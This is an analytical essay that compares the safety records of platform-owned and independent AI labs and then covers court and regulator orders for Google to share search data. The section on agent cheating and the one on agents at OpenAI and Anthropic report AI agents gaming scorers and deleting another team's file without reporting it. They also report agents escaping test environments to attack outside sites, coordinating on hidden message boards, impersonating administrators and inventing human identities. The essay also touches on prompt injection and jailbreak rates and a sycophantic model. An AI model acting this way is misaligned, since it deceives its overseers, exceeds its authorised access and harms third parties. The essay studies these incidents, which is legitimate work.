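The reputation argument holds that a platform's parent will be careful because it has a brand, advertisers and regulators to worry about. Choi and colleagues provide a simple way to examine it. With no chance to test and only one period to consider, a firm releases a model if

λ < 1/(1 + L)

Here L can stand for any cost of failure relative to the profit from a safe release, including lost advertising. Some invented figures show why the argument can go either way:

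| Situation | Profit from a safe release | Loss from an unsafe one | Releases if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent would lose advertisers | $5 billion | $20 billion | 20% |
| Independent lab with $5 billion to lose | $5 billion | $5 billion | 50% |
| Parent would only pay a fine | $5 billion | $1 billion | 83% |
| Parent puts the model into all its products | $20 billion | $20 billion | 50% |

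A large parent company can lose more than a small lab is worth, which is a good reason to expect it to be more cautious. This reason is weaker if the only penalty is a fine the parent can easily pay, or if the parent can earn much more by putting the model into products people already use. A failure in those products would reach more people, though, so the loss might also be larger. Anthropic is now a listed company that could lose a great deal too, so independent labs differ less from large parents in this respect than they did as start-ups.

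Advertisers also react to failures they can see. An offensive chatbot is embarrassing the same day, but a model that makes cyberattacks slightly easier may never embarrass anyone in particular. Choi and colleagues calculate that, for a firm with no competitors, liability should equal the harm to society divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. If a disaster would do harm worth ten times the firm's profit, and consumers benefit as much as the firm does, liability should be five times the profit. Lost advertising revenue won't necessarily equal that amount. For the largest disasters, the harm to society could exceed the company's value.

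Customers can also pressure labs to be safer. The security think tank CNAS (2026) argues that how a company makes money affects how much safety and security its users demand. A bank that buys an AI model may ask for test results that a person using a free chatbot never thinks about. This could make an independent lab with many business customers more careful than a platform that earns its money from advertising.

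*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a related problem in which several firms build competing products on one provider's model. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because part of the benefit goes to others. Vertical integration could help, because a company that builds products on its own model keeps more of the benefit. But if that company also keeps rival products out, it weakens the competition that led product firms to invest in safety.

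The deep-pocket argument is that a rich parent company can pay for a delay. A lab that costs $1 billion a month to run needs $3 billion to spend three more months on testing. Alphabet could find that money more easily than a lab that has to raise it from investors. But the money could also buy more chips and speed the lab up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but lowers the risk of disaster when there are few firms and raises it when there are many.

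Even a delay that a parent company can afford may not slow the race. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab has without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less than that.

A parent company might also supply data that makes models safer. A social network has records of scams, hacked accounts and harassment, which could help its lab train a model to recognize them. Labs may use some of the extra safety to go faster. Gan calculates that if all labs' safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace. But the labs would put more computing power into capability, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Stafford and colleagues find that a safety improvement can even raise overall risk by persuading competitors to deploy something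 they had considered too dangerous.

### What evidence would separate these views

The most useful evidence would be how long each lab tests its models, what it does when a test finds a problem, and how both change as its lead grows or shrinks.

| View | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A secure lead makes a lab careful | A lab tests for longer after its lead widens and cuts tests short when a rival catches up |
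| Followers gamble | Labs some way behind test less than the leader, then test more once they draw level |
| A data loop makes labs hurry | Labs release early mainly in products that improve most from user data, such as coding tools |
| A parent's reputation makes a lab careful | Platform-owned labs hold back models that independent labs would release, especially after bad publicity |
| A parent can absorb the cost of failure | Fines don't change a lab's releases, and the parent adds untested models to products with many users |

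Simple comparisons between labs could mislead. A leading lab usually has the most capable model, which can do more harm and so needs more testing. Longer tests therefore don't necessarily mean that the lead made the lab careful. A platform-owned lab may also release late because its engineers are slow or because a large company needs more approvals.

It would be better to compare the same lab before and after a change in its access to data. A data-sharing order with a fixed starting date could allow this. If a secure lead makes labs careful, a leader forced to share its data should shorten its safety tests once rivals start using the data. If the main danger is that trailing labs cut safety to catch up, the labs that receive the data should start testing more.

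## Safety records of platform-owned and independent labs

Among the five main American labs, the two without a platform have better safety grades than the three with one, but the gap closes when Chinese and European labs are included. The two groups' failures also differ in kind. The best-known ones at Meta and xAI involved text or images that a chatbot produced for the public, while those at OpenAI and Anthropic involved agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) breaking out of test environments.

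### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from benchmark scores to whistleblowing rules. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, and the overall score is the average of the six area grades.

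| Lab | Large platform | Overall score | Current harms | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 2.66 | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | No | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Shopping sites | 0.87 | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | F | D | D |
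| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | No | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47, more than a full letter grade above the 1.33 average of the three American labs that have a platform, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But all five labs without a platform average 1.32, almost the same as those three. DeepSeek and Mistral are also independent and score lower than Anthropic and OpenAI, so independence alone does not explain the higher scores.

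If owning a platform makes a lab careless with the public, the effect is most likely to show in the column on current harms. Meta and xAI do badly there, but Google has the same grade as OpenAI, and Mistral, which has no social network, fails. The column also combines benchmark results, watermarking, privacy, military work and incident handling, and one of the experts objected that it did not fully represent current harm.

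In the half year between the previous edition of the ranking, which Fortune (2025) covered, and July 2026, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Both owned or shared an owner with a large platform throughout. Some of xAI's fall may be due to its not answering the institute's questionnaire, which had not happened before. The institute admits that it has trouble telling whether a lab does little or just discloses little. Two of its 37 indicators are answering its own questionnaire and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute.

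The institute's most useful finding about racing is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. That looks like racing, and it happened at two independent labs and two platform-owned ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

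A lab without a parent company can also have weak internal checks. The experts wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, they could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release without the executives' consent. At xAI, they found no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

### Frameworks and model reports

A safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what the lab will do about them. A model report, or system card, describes the tests a lab ran on a model. A missing report is some of the best public evidence that a lab skimped on safety, because outsiders can check the dates.

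In 2025, both platform-owned and independent labs released models without an accompanying safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, calling it experimental, and published a short report about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 and published its report six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and published no report, saying it was not a frontier model. When a report is late, customers use the model before outsiders can see what the lab tested, though the lab may have run the tests before release.

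The labs differ more clearly in the content of their reports. For the 2026 index, two experts judged OpenAI's range of tests the broadest, and one praised Anthropic's work on scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. Google's reports were a little less detailed. Meta tested more than before but left out manipulation. xAI had no results on whether its models could do AI research, which one expert counted among its "gaping holes". This ranking resembles the labs' ranking by capability at the time, and it puts Google much closer to the independent labs than to xAI.

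### How often agents cheat

The index grades companies on what they disclose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in early December 2026, tests the models themselves. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent either satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job or crosses a boundary to finish it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

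Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 such scenarios, with five runs of each variant:

| Model | Lab | Large platform | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | No | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | No | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | No | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | Yes | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | No | 14.1% |
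| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | Yes | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | Yes | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | Yes | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but this is not strong evidence that independent labs are more careful, because cheating rates also varied widely within Google. Neon and 3.8 Flash, the models at either end of Google's range, are 54.8 percentage points apart, although Google owned the same platforms when it built both. That gap is larger than the 50.1 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Anthropic's older Opus 5 also cheated more often than Neon did.

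Small differences between the top models mean little. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one and never in the others gets 4%. Faisal gives an error range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The upper end is just below Neon's score, which also has some error. Grok 4.7's score is too high to explain this way.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, thinks much of the difference in rates comes from training methods. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the institute found cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it ran through cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate at 7.8%. These percentages aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks were different, but they do show that independent labs had not always had cheating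 under control.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) mentions a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, many of which take hours. Training that rewards an agent for passing an automatic test can also reward it for cheating on the test. If that is what went wrong with Grok, X did not contribute to the problem. SpaceXAI also promised its "best-calibrated safeguards to date" in the announcement. That description may be true for requests for dangerous information even if the safeguards do not stop an agent from cheating.

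Labs rank differently on other benchmarks in the tracker. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document. Google's decades of experience fighting spam in Search and Gmail may well have helped, though nobody has shown that it did. Attackers seeking help with biological weapons broke through Neon's safeguards in 6.2% of single attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra's in 2.9%.

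Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to developers. Gray Swan's *Latest News* names Anthropic and OpenAI as users of its security platform, and also says every major frontier lab trusts the company. Gray Swan therefore has a conflict of interest, but it doesn't obviously favour the independent labs.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

None of these tests covers what happens when a lab connects its model to a social network. On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X replied to users with posts that praised Adolf Hitler, tied people with Jewish surnames to hatred of white people, and called Grok "MechaHitler". X deleted many of the posts, and xAI temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

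xAI apologised four days later and explained the cause. A software update, live for about 16 hours, had brought back old instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, to keep its replies engaging, and not to worry about offending the politically correct. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok produced more of the same.

Live posts on X keep Grok's answers current, but in this case they also introduced the problem, because Grok imitated them. Its replies then appeared in X threads, where everyone reading could see them. The instruction to be engaging suits a business that makes money by holding people's attention and selling advertising.

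A lab without its own platform has done much the same thing. In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter (now X), which it didn't own. Users got it to post racist messages within hours, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Perplexity has also run a reply bot on X. X could have suspended either bot over its owner's objections, but with Grok the same company wrote the bot and policed the network. That overlap depended more on common control than on the merger, since X had offered replies from Grok some weeks before xAI bought X.

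The consequences were mild. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland's digital minister said the government would complain to the European Commission. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the posts. If concern for reputation makes labs careful, we would expect xAI to have at least delayed the launch. On July 14 the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

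### Sexualised images on X

In late December 2025, X added a button that let people edit posted pictures with Grok. Users began asking Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in those pictures, and it posted the results as replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok's account posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 appeared to show children. The second estimate rests on roughly a hundred images in the sample. The group didn't examine the requests behind the images, so the 3 million includes an unknown number based on fictional people or made with the consent of the person shown. Even if only a tenth were edits of real people made without their consent, there would be 300,000 such images.

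X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026. About a week later, it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later.

Other companies' models could make such pictures too. That December, WIRED reported that people were using ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures, and "nudify" apps had existed for years. But someone using ChatGPT has to save the photograph, upload it and then post the result somewhere. If half of the people gave up at each step, one in eight would finish. On X the photograph, the tool and the audience were in one place, and the victim often saw the picture under her own post. This is the clearest case in which integration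 itself increased the harm.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and minors

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta policy document of more than 200 pages that told staff what the company's chatbots could say. The document allowed the chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

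Reuters also reported that Mark Zuckerberg had criticised managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety limits made the chatbots boring. This fits the idea that a lab owned by a social network takes on its owner's focus on engagement. Teenagers already used the apps that contained the chatbots, so a bad rule could affect millions of them.

Afterwards, 44 American attorneys general wrote to AI companies about child safety, and Meta retrained its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters.

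Independent companies had similar trouble. Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots and owns no large platform, was sued over the suicide of a 14-year-old user and later barred minors from open-ended chats. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025. When the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about companion chatbots that September, it sent orders to OpenAI and Character.AI as well as to Alphabet, Meta, Snap and xAI. OpenAI's GPT-4o update earlier that year, which flattered users, had shown that a lab can pursue users' approval without having advertisers or a newsfeed. The pressure for engagement seems to come from selling to consumers, which platforms do on a very large scale but independent labs do too.

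### Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The worst incidents at independent labs did not require the lab to own a data platform. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. They created an account that copied an administrator's name but replaced one Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

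Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79* that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had hacked into outside firms from supposedly secure internal environments. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on both companies' models also took unauthorised actions online during a British government evaluation. Moody adds that some of these agents invented human identities to trick people.

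By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune. Platform-owned labs have announced only a few, but this doesn't show that their agents misbehave less, because the number of published cases also depends on how hard a lab looks for incidents and how many it discloses. A lab that catches half its incidents would report 19 if it had 38 and published all those it caught, or if it had 190 and published a fifth of those it caught. A lab that never looks would report none, however many it had.

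OpenAI's openness has been uneven. It let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions. But Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before telling anyone. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government learned of it only in September.

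Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal wrote that it was more deceptive and worse at staying within its authorised tasks. This is rare direct evidence of a lab giving up a release for safety, and OpenAI did it while Anthropic was ahead and Google was about to catch up. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so the delay hurt it less than it would have hurt a lab with an older model. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and cheated least in Gray Swan's test.

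On November 24 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable and others wanted training to stop. Employees of the most advanced labs have the most advanced models to fear, so their fear is poor evidence that independence makes a lab reckless. It does suggest that one can infer little about a lab's unreleased models from a good grade in the index or a low rate of cheating in a released model.

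### Explanations other than ownership

Leadership explains some of the differences in safety records better than ownership does. Google and Meta both own large platforms, but only Google's safety grades are close to OpenAI's. During the scandal over Grok's images, CNN reported that Musk had been unhappy about limits on the image generator and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. A different owner of X might have kept the limits. But integration and leadership are hard to separate completely, because putting a lab and a network under one person also removes the people who could have refused that person's demands.

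The three companies with failing grades on the index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023 and are the youngest of the nine. If grades had nothing to do with age, the three youngest would take the bottom three places once in 84 times. That figure overstates the evidence for age, since one can always find some trait that the worst three share. The age ranking also depends on how one dates Meta, whose research group goes back to 2013 but which reorganised its AI work under a new lab in 2025. Still, a young lab has had less time to write frameworks and hire people to run tests, and it has established rivals to catch.

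Disclosure affects the apparent safety records of both independent and platform-owned labs. Anthropic and OpenAI publish more, which raises their grades for information sharing but also lengthens the list of their known incidents. Some failures on platforms become public without any disclosure by the company, as Grok's posts did immediately. If a Google agent misbehaved on an internal network, the company could keep it secret much more easily.

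Market position is the remaining possible explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the index and also make the most capable models, which is consistent with the idea that a lead gives a lab time to be careful, while followers have more reason to take risks. xAI's conduct in July 2025 is harder to explain this way. Its models were at or near the top of the rankings, yet it released Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts and before publishing a safety report. It may have thought its lead was too narrow to justify slowing down.

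## Court and regulator orders to share search data

Google has to share search data with rivals in both the United States and the European Union, and AI labs can apply for it in both places. The data includes records of what people search for and click on. In the United States, the requirement is part of Judge Amit Mehta's remedy in the search monopoly case. In the European Union, it comes from the Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large platforms whether or not they have broken competition law.

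### Why the American order covers AI

No witness at the original trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. Mehta wrote that the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing put it at the center of the case, and that by then tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they used to look up on Google. He decided that the remedy also had to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to AI.

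Google objected that AI products were outside the markets in which it had broken the law. Mehta answered that Google was merging AI with search by building AI Overviews and AI Mode into its search engine. But he narrowed the government's definition of AI products, which would have covered almost any software that uses AI. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which he issued with the final judgment on December 5, limits the order to AI products that mainly answer questions on a wide range of topics using public information. That includes ChatGPT and Gemini but not the AI features in Google Photos or Gmail. Mehta also defined Google to include DeepMind, so that Alphabet could not escape the order by moving work to another subsidiary.

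### Who qualifies

Under the *Final Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, only a "qualified competitor" can get the data. A company may apply if it offers, or could start to offer, a search engine, search advertising or a general question-answering AI product in the United States. It must meet data security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to national security. It also needs a plan to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for search or search advertising. The federal government and the states that sued decide who qualifies, with advice from a five-person Technical Committee, and each company must requalify every year.

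The words "or with" help AI labs because a chatbot can compete with search engines even though it isn't one. Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble requalifying. Anthropic could probably make a similar case for Claude, though it would need a plan aimed at search, not just at selling coding tools. A Chinese lab might well fail the national security test.

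### The index and the user data

Within 30 days of a company's certification, Google has to give it a description of every page in Google's web index. Each description consists of an identifier, the page's address, the dates when Google first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score, a device label and a note of any duplicates. Witnesses told Mehta that a new search company can build an index that answers 80% of queries fairly soon, but that the remaining 20% depend on obscure pages. Google's list would show where many of those pages are.

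The list doesn't include the text of the pages, so a rival still has to copy each page itself. That makes the list less valuable to OpenAI and Anthropic, because many publishers that allow Google's crawler block theirs. Judge Mehta also decided in September 2025 that each company would get a single snapshot of the index, although the government had asked for regular updates. The snapshot won't help a rival find pages that appear later.

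The user data comes from two of Google's ranking systems. Glue is a huge log that records queries, the results Google showed, and what people did next, such as clicking on or hovering over a link. RankEmbed is an AI model that can find a relevant page even if the page lacks some of the words in the query. Google trained it on search logs from a 70-day period and on scores from human raters. Rivals will get the logs behind both systems, but not the raters' scores or the models.

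Google has to release this data at least twice, and the court will decide how many releases there are. Suppose search data loses half its value every year and Google makes two releases three years apart. Just before the second release, a rival's copy would be worth an eighth of its original value, while Google gets new data every day. Google can charge only the marginal cost, or the extra cost of supplying the data, so the price is low.

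Google's economic expert, Kevin Murphy, argued that repeated sharing would weaken Google's reason to improve search, since rivals would get part of the benefit. Mehta took the concern seriously and kept Google's ranking technology out of the order. He thought competition in AI would force Google to keep investing anyway.

### Why Mehta left out Gemini's training data

The government also wanted Google to share the user data it trains its AI models on. Mehta refused because he had seen little evidence that this data gave Gemini an advantage. Google had considered pretraining its base Gemini models on records of queries and clicks but decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. Gemini also did no better than rival chatbots on tests of factual accuracy.

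This is some of the best evidence on whether search logs help a frontier model, because Google already had the logs and could have used them without needing a licence. It counts against the claim that a search engine's interaction data gives its owner a large advantage in pretraining. It is weaker evidence about post-training, since Google's search team does adapt Gemini for search tasks. The evidence also dates from the first half of 2025.

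### Syndication

Building a search engine takes years, so Mehta also ordered syndication, in which a rival sends its users' queries to Google and displays the results Google returns. Each licence lasts five years. A rival can use Google for up to 40% of its American queries in the first year, and the limit then falls to push it toward independence. A chatbot that handles 100 million American searches a day could send 40 million of them to Google in the first year. If it can't answer the hardest 20% well, it would need to send only 20 million.

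The government also wanted Google to syndicate its search results at marginal cost. Brave, a small company with its own search index, warned that this would ruin its business of selling search results and reward companies that put their own name on Google's results. Judge Mehta agreed and required Google only to match the best price it gives any other customer.

A rival can choose which queries to send and how to present the results, so a chatbot can use the results to write an answer instead of showing a page of links. But the queries must come from people in the United States, and "synthetic queries" don't qualify. The judgment doesn't define the term, so there could be a dispute over whether it covers searches by AI agents, which may run a dozen to answer one question. Mehta had earlier described synthetic queries as made-up ones that a company runs to test or improve its search engine,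 which suggests that searches on a real user's behalf should count.

Mehta refused to make Google syndicate FastSearch, which it built for jobs such as grounding its models' answers in web pages. FastSearch is quicker than ordinary Google Search but less reliable, so he thought it would do little for rival search engines. Google sells it as part of a cloud service, and the government had not asked him to make Google accept rivals as customers of that service. Under the order, AI labs can therefore get Google's ordinary search results but not FastSearch.

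### Whether American recipients can train models

The judgment doesn't expressly stop rivals from training models on the index and user data. Their licence must limit their use of the data to serving users through a search engine, search advertising or an AI product. The government worried that "serving users" might mean only displaying results, but Mehta explained that companies could also use the data to improve their algorithms and products, as long as they were trying to build a competitive product in the relevant markets.

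OpenAI could therefore train the search system behind ChatGPT on Google's click records. It could also argue that improving its general-purpose model serves ChatGPT's users, though Google would probably object that this goes beyond competing in search. But Google said rivals should not train language models on syndicated results, and Mehta agreed, adding that he didn't think the judgment allowed it.

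### The start date and the appeals

The judgment took effect on February 3, 2026, 60 days after Mehta entered it, and lasts six years. A five-year syndication licence signed near the end of that period would run its full term, into early 2037. Sharing the user data depends on privacy safeguards, which the government and the states must choose with the Technical Committee. Google then has up to six months to build them.

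In January 2026 Google appealed and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing and syndication duties until the appeal was over. The two sides later argued in his court about how to carry out the order. According to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google complained that the government and the states wanted measures that went beyond his ruling.

The government and the states also appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported that they want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states argue that Google could otherwise use the proceeds of its past violations to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google argues that it won by competing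 on the merits and that doing so is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

If Google wins on appeal, the data-sharing order loses its legal basis. A victory for the government could also weaken the case for sharing. Mehta considered sharing more necessary because he was letting Google keep paying for defaults, so rivals would have to win users with better search. If the appeals court bans the payments, Google can argue that rivals need less data. But Mehta's main reason for sharing, that Google collected part of the data through illegal contracts, would still apply.

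### Google's first European dataset

Since March 2024, Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising users' personal data. In Google's first attempt to comply, its privacy filter removed nearly all the data that rivals lacked. The same could happen under the American order.

According to an account of the European Commission's decision by the trade news site PPC Land (2026), Google included a query in the dataset only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed 90 to 100% of distinct queries but only 30 to 40% of total searches, because a few popular queries account for a large share of searches. For example, if 650 of 1,000 searches are for the same five things and the other 350 are all different,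 removing the 350 cuts total searches by 35% but distinct queries by almost 99%.

A small search engine already sees plenty of popular queries and needs data on the rare ones. The search data Google licensed in Europe was 4.5 months old on average. A full set for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. A frontier lab could easily have afforded that but could not apply, because Google excluded chatbots from its licensing programme. Only one company took out a licence, and it acquired just a small sample.

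### The new anonymisation method

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission told Google in detail how to share the data. *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), the Commission's questions and answers on the decision, outlines the new method, and PPC Land reports the thresholds.

Google first removes account names, IP addresses, exact times and other details that could identify the person searching. It then checks each part of a query separately. A word, full name, address or phone number passes if more than 50 signed-in users across the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have used it in searches over 13 months. Google also drops roughly the longest 5% of distinct queries in each language.

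Suppose only two people have searched for "accordion strap repair ghent". The old filter would have removed the query because fewer than 30 people had typed it. The new one keeps it if all four words are common enough on their own. If one of them added a private individual's full name, the new filter would probably remove that query, since few names appear in more than 50 people's searches.

Next, Google checks how many people searched that day in the same language, from the same region and on the same type of device. If there are fewer than 1,000, it replaces the region with the country, and if the group is still too small, it removes the record. People in the same group can search for different things. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

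Google can link up to three related queries from the same person. If someone searches for "jaguar", clicks on nothing and then searches for "jaguar car", a rival can learn what the first query probably meant.

The test on words and names removes only 10 to 20% of distinct queries. With the length limit also applied, about three-quarters or more should reach the group check. A larger share of long, conversational questions will be removed, which is a drawback for chatbot developers. Google also has to share only the first query of each AI Mode session, and the Commission has not yet decided how it should share data from Gemini. Rivals will therefore learn more from the dataset about ordinary searches than about how people talk to an AI.

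### Eligibility, price and timetable

Google argued that chatbots had no right to the data because they were virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission replied that the part of a chatbot that looks things up has to crawl, index and rank pages like any other search engine. A company can apply for the data if it has offered search in the EU for two years, or if it is less than two years old and has raised more than €50 million. Either way, it must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. ChatGPT should easily meet these conditions.

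Google can refuse companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious risk to cybersecurity or data protection. One sign of such a risk is a law requiring companies to report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to be exploiting them. China has such a law, so Chinese labs could have difficulty getting the data, although the Commission's test is whether the country controls a company, not just where the company is based. Every applicant must also pass an independent audit before it gets any data, then further audits at least once a year.

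Recipients will get new data daily, but the searches it covers will be at least seven days old. Because of this delay, the data can show which websites usually answer questions about tenancy law, but not which pages people are finding useful during an election night. Each recipient can have access for up to five years, and Google must offer the data for as long as the EU regulates its search engine as a gatekeeper.

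Google and the Commission disagreed most about price. Google wanted to charge what the data was worth, which it valued at $20 billion to $25 billion by one method. The Commission limited the price to the cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a reasonable return on Google's investment in doing so. Recipients will split the shared costs. If the system cost €20 million to set up and €10 million a year to run, each of five recipients would pay €4 million at the start and €2 million a year, before the return and any costs of its own. Google may add a margin for very large companies, which could include OpenAI and Anthropic.

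Under the European Commission's deadlines, Google had to publish its application process by the end of August, offer template licences and test samples in September, and finish the anonymised dataset in November. It must set the final price and start sharing data in January 2027. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that start date.

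### The privacy dispute

Google appealed against the decision in September 2026. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the January deadline still applies unless a court intervenes. Google's main objection is that recipients could work out who made some of the searches. It told journalists in April that its security team had needed less than two hours to defeat the Commission's proposed anonymisation method and link queries to named people, in some cases revealing sensitive details such as a pregnancy. It also argued that the law requires data to be anonymous before it leaves Google, so contracts with recipients can't make up for weak anonymisation.

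In 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs with numbers in place of names, and readers identified one woman by combining her searches about her health, her town and her family name. The Commission's method makes such identification harder by breaking up each person's search history, and recipients must not try to reassemble it or combine it with other data. They must also keep the data in a separate, secure system and delete it within 13 months.

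The Commission replied that Google had exaggerated the risk. Google had used 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power over at least two months, without any of the security controls that recipients must have. The Commission said Google's examples were carefully chosen worst cases and did not show that an attacker could find a particular person or identify many people at once. The Commission also raised the group size from 50 to 1,000 after consulting on its first draft, so the two-hour attack targeted a weaker method than the one it adopted.

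Two outside experts tested the method for the Commission. They used a language model to group queries that might have come from the same person, then examined the five most sensitive of the 30,000 groups. None led directly to an identification. In another test, an attacker trying to link moderately similar queries in a group of 1,000 was right as little as 10% of the time. Linking five queries takes four correct guesses, so at that rate the attacker would succeed about once in 10,000 tries if each guess were independent.

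These tests don't settle the question. Five groups is a very small sample for a dataset with billions of records, and very similar queries were much easier to link. Google found that the experts' report gave one success rate as 20% when it was about 50%. The Commission called this error clerical. In a week of European data, Google also counted about 2,400 queries that contained both a name and an exact address. The Commission considered this extremely rare, but it comes to about 125,000 a year. Google counted these queries without applying the rule on names and addresses, which should remove most of them.

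Google's request for more testing was reasonable, even though it has an obvious interest in keeping the data to itself and admitted paying several people who responded to the Commission's consultation. In June it proposed 60 days to develop a better method and 30 days of independent tests, but the Commission said it had to finish within the six months set by law. The Commission can still change the method if independent tests find a serious weakness, but by then recipients may already have some of the data, and contracts could not reverse a leak.

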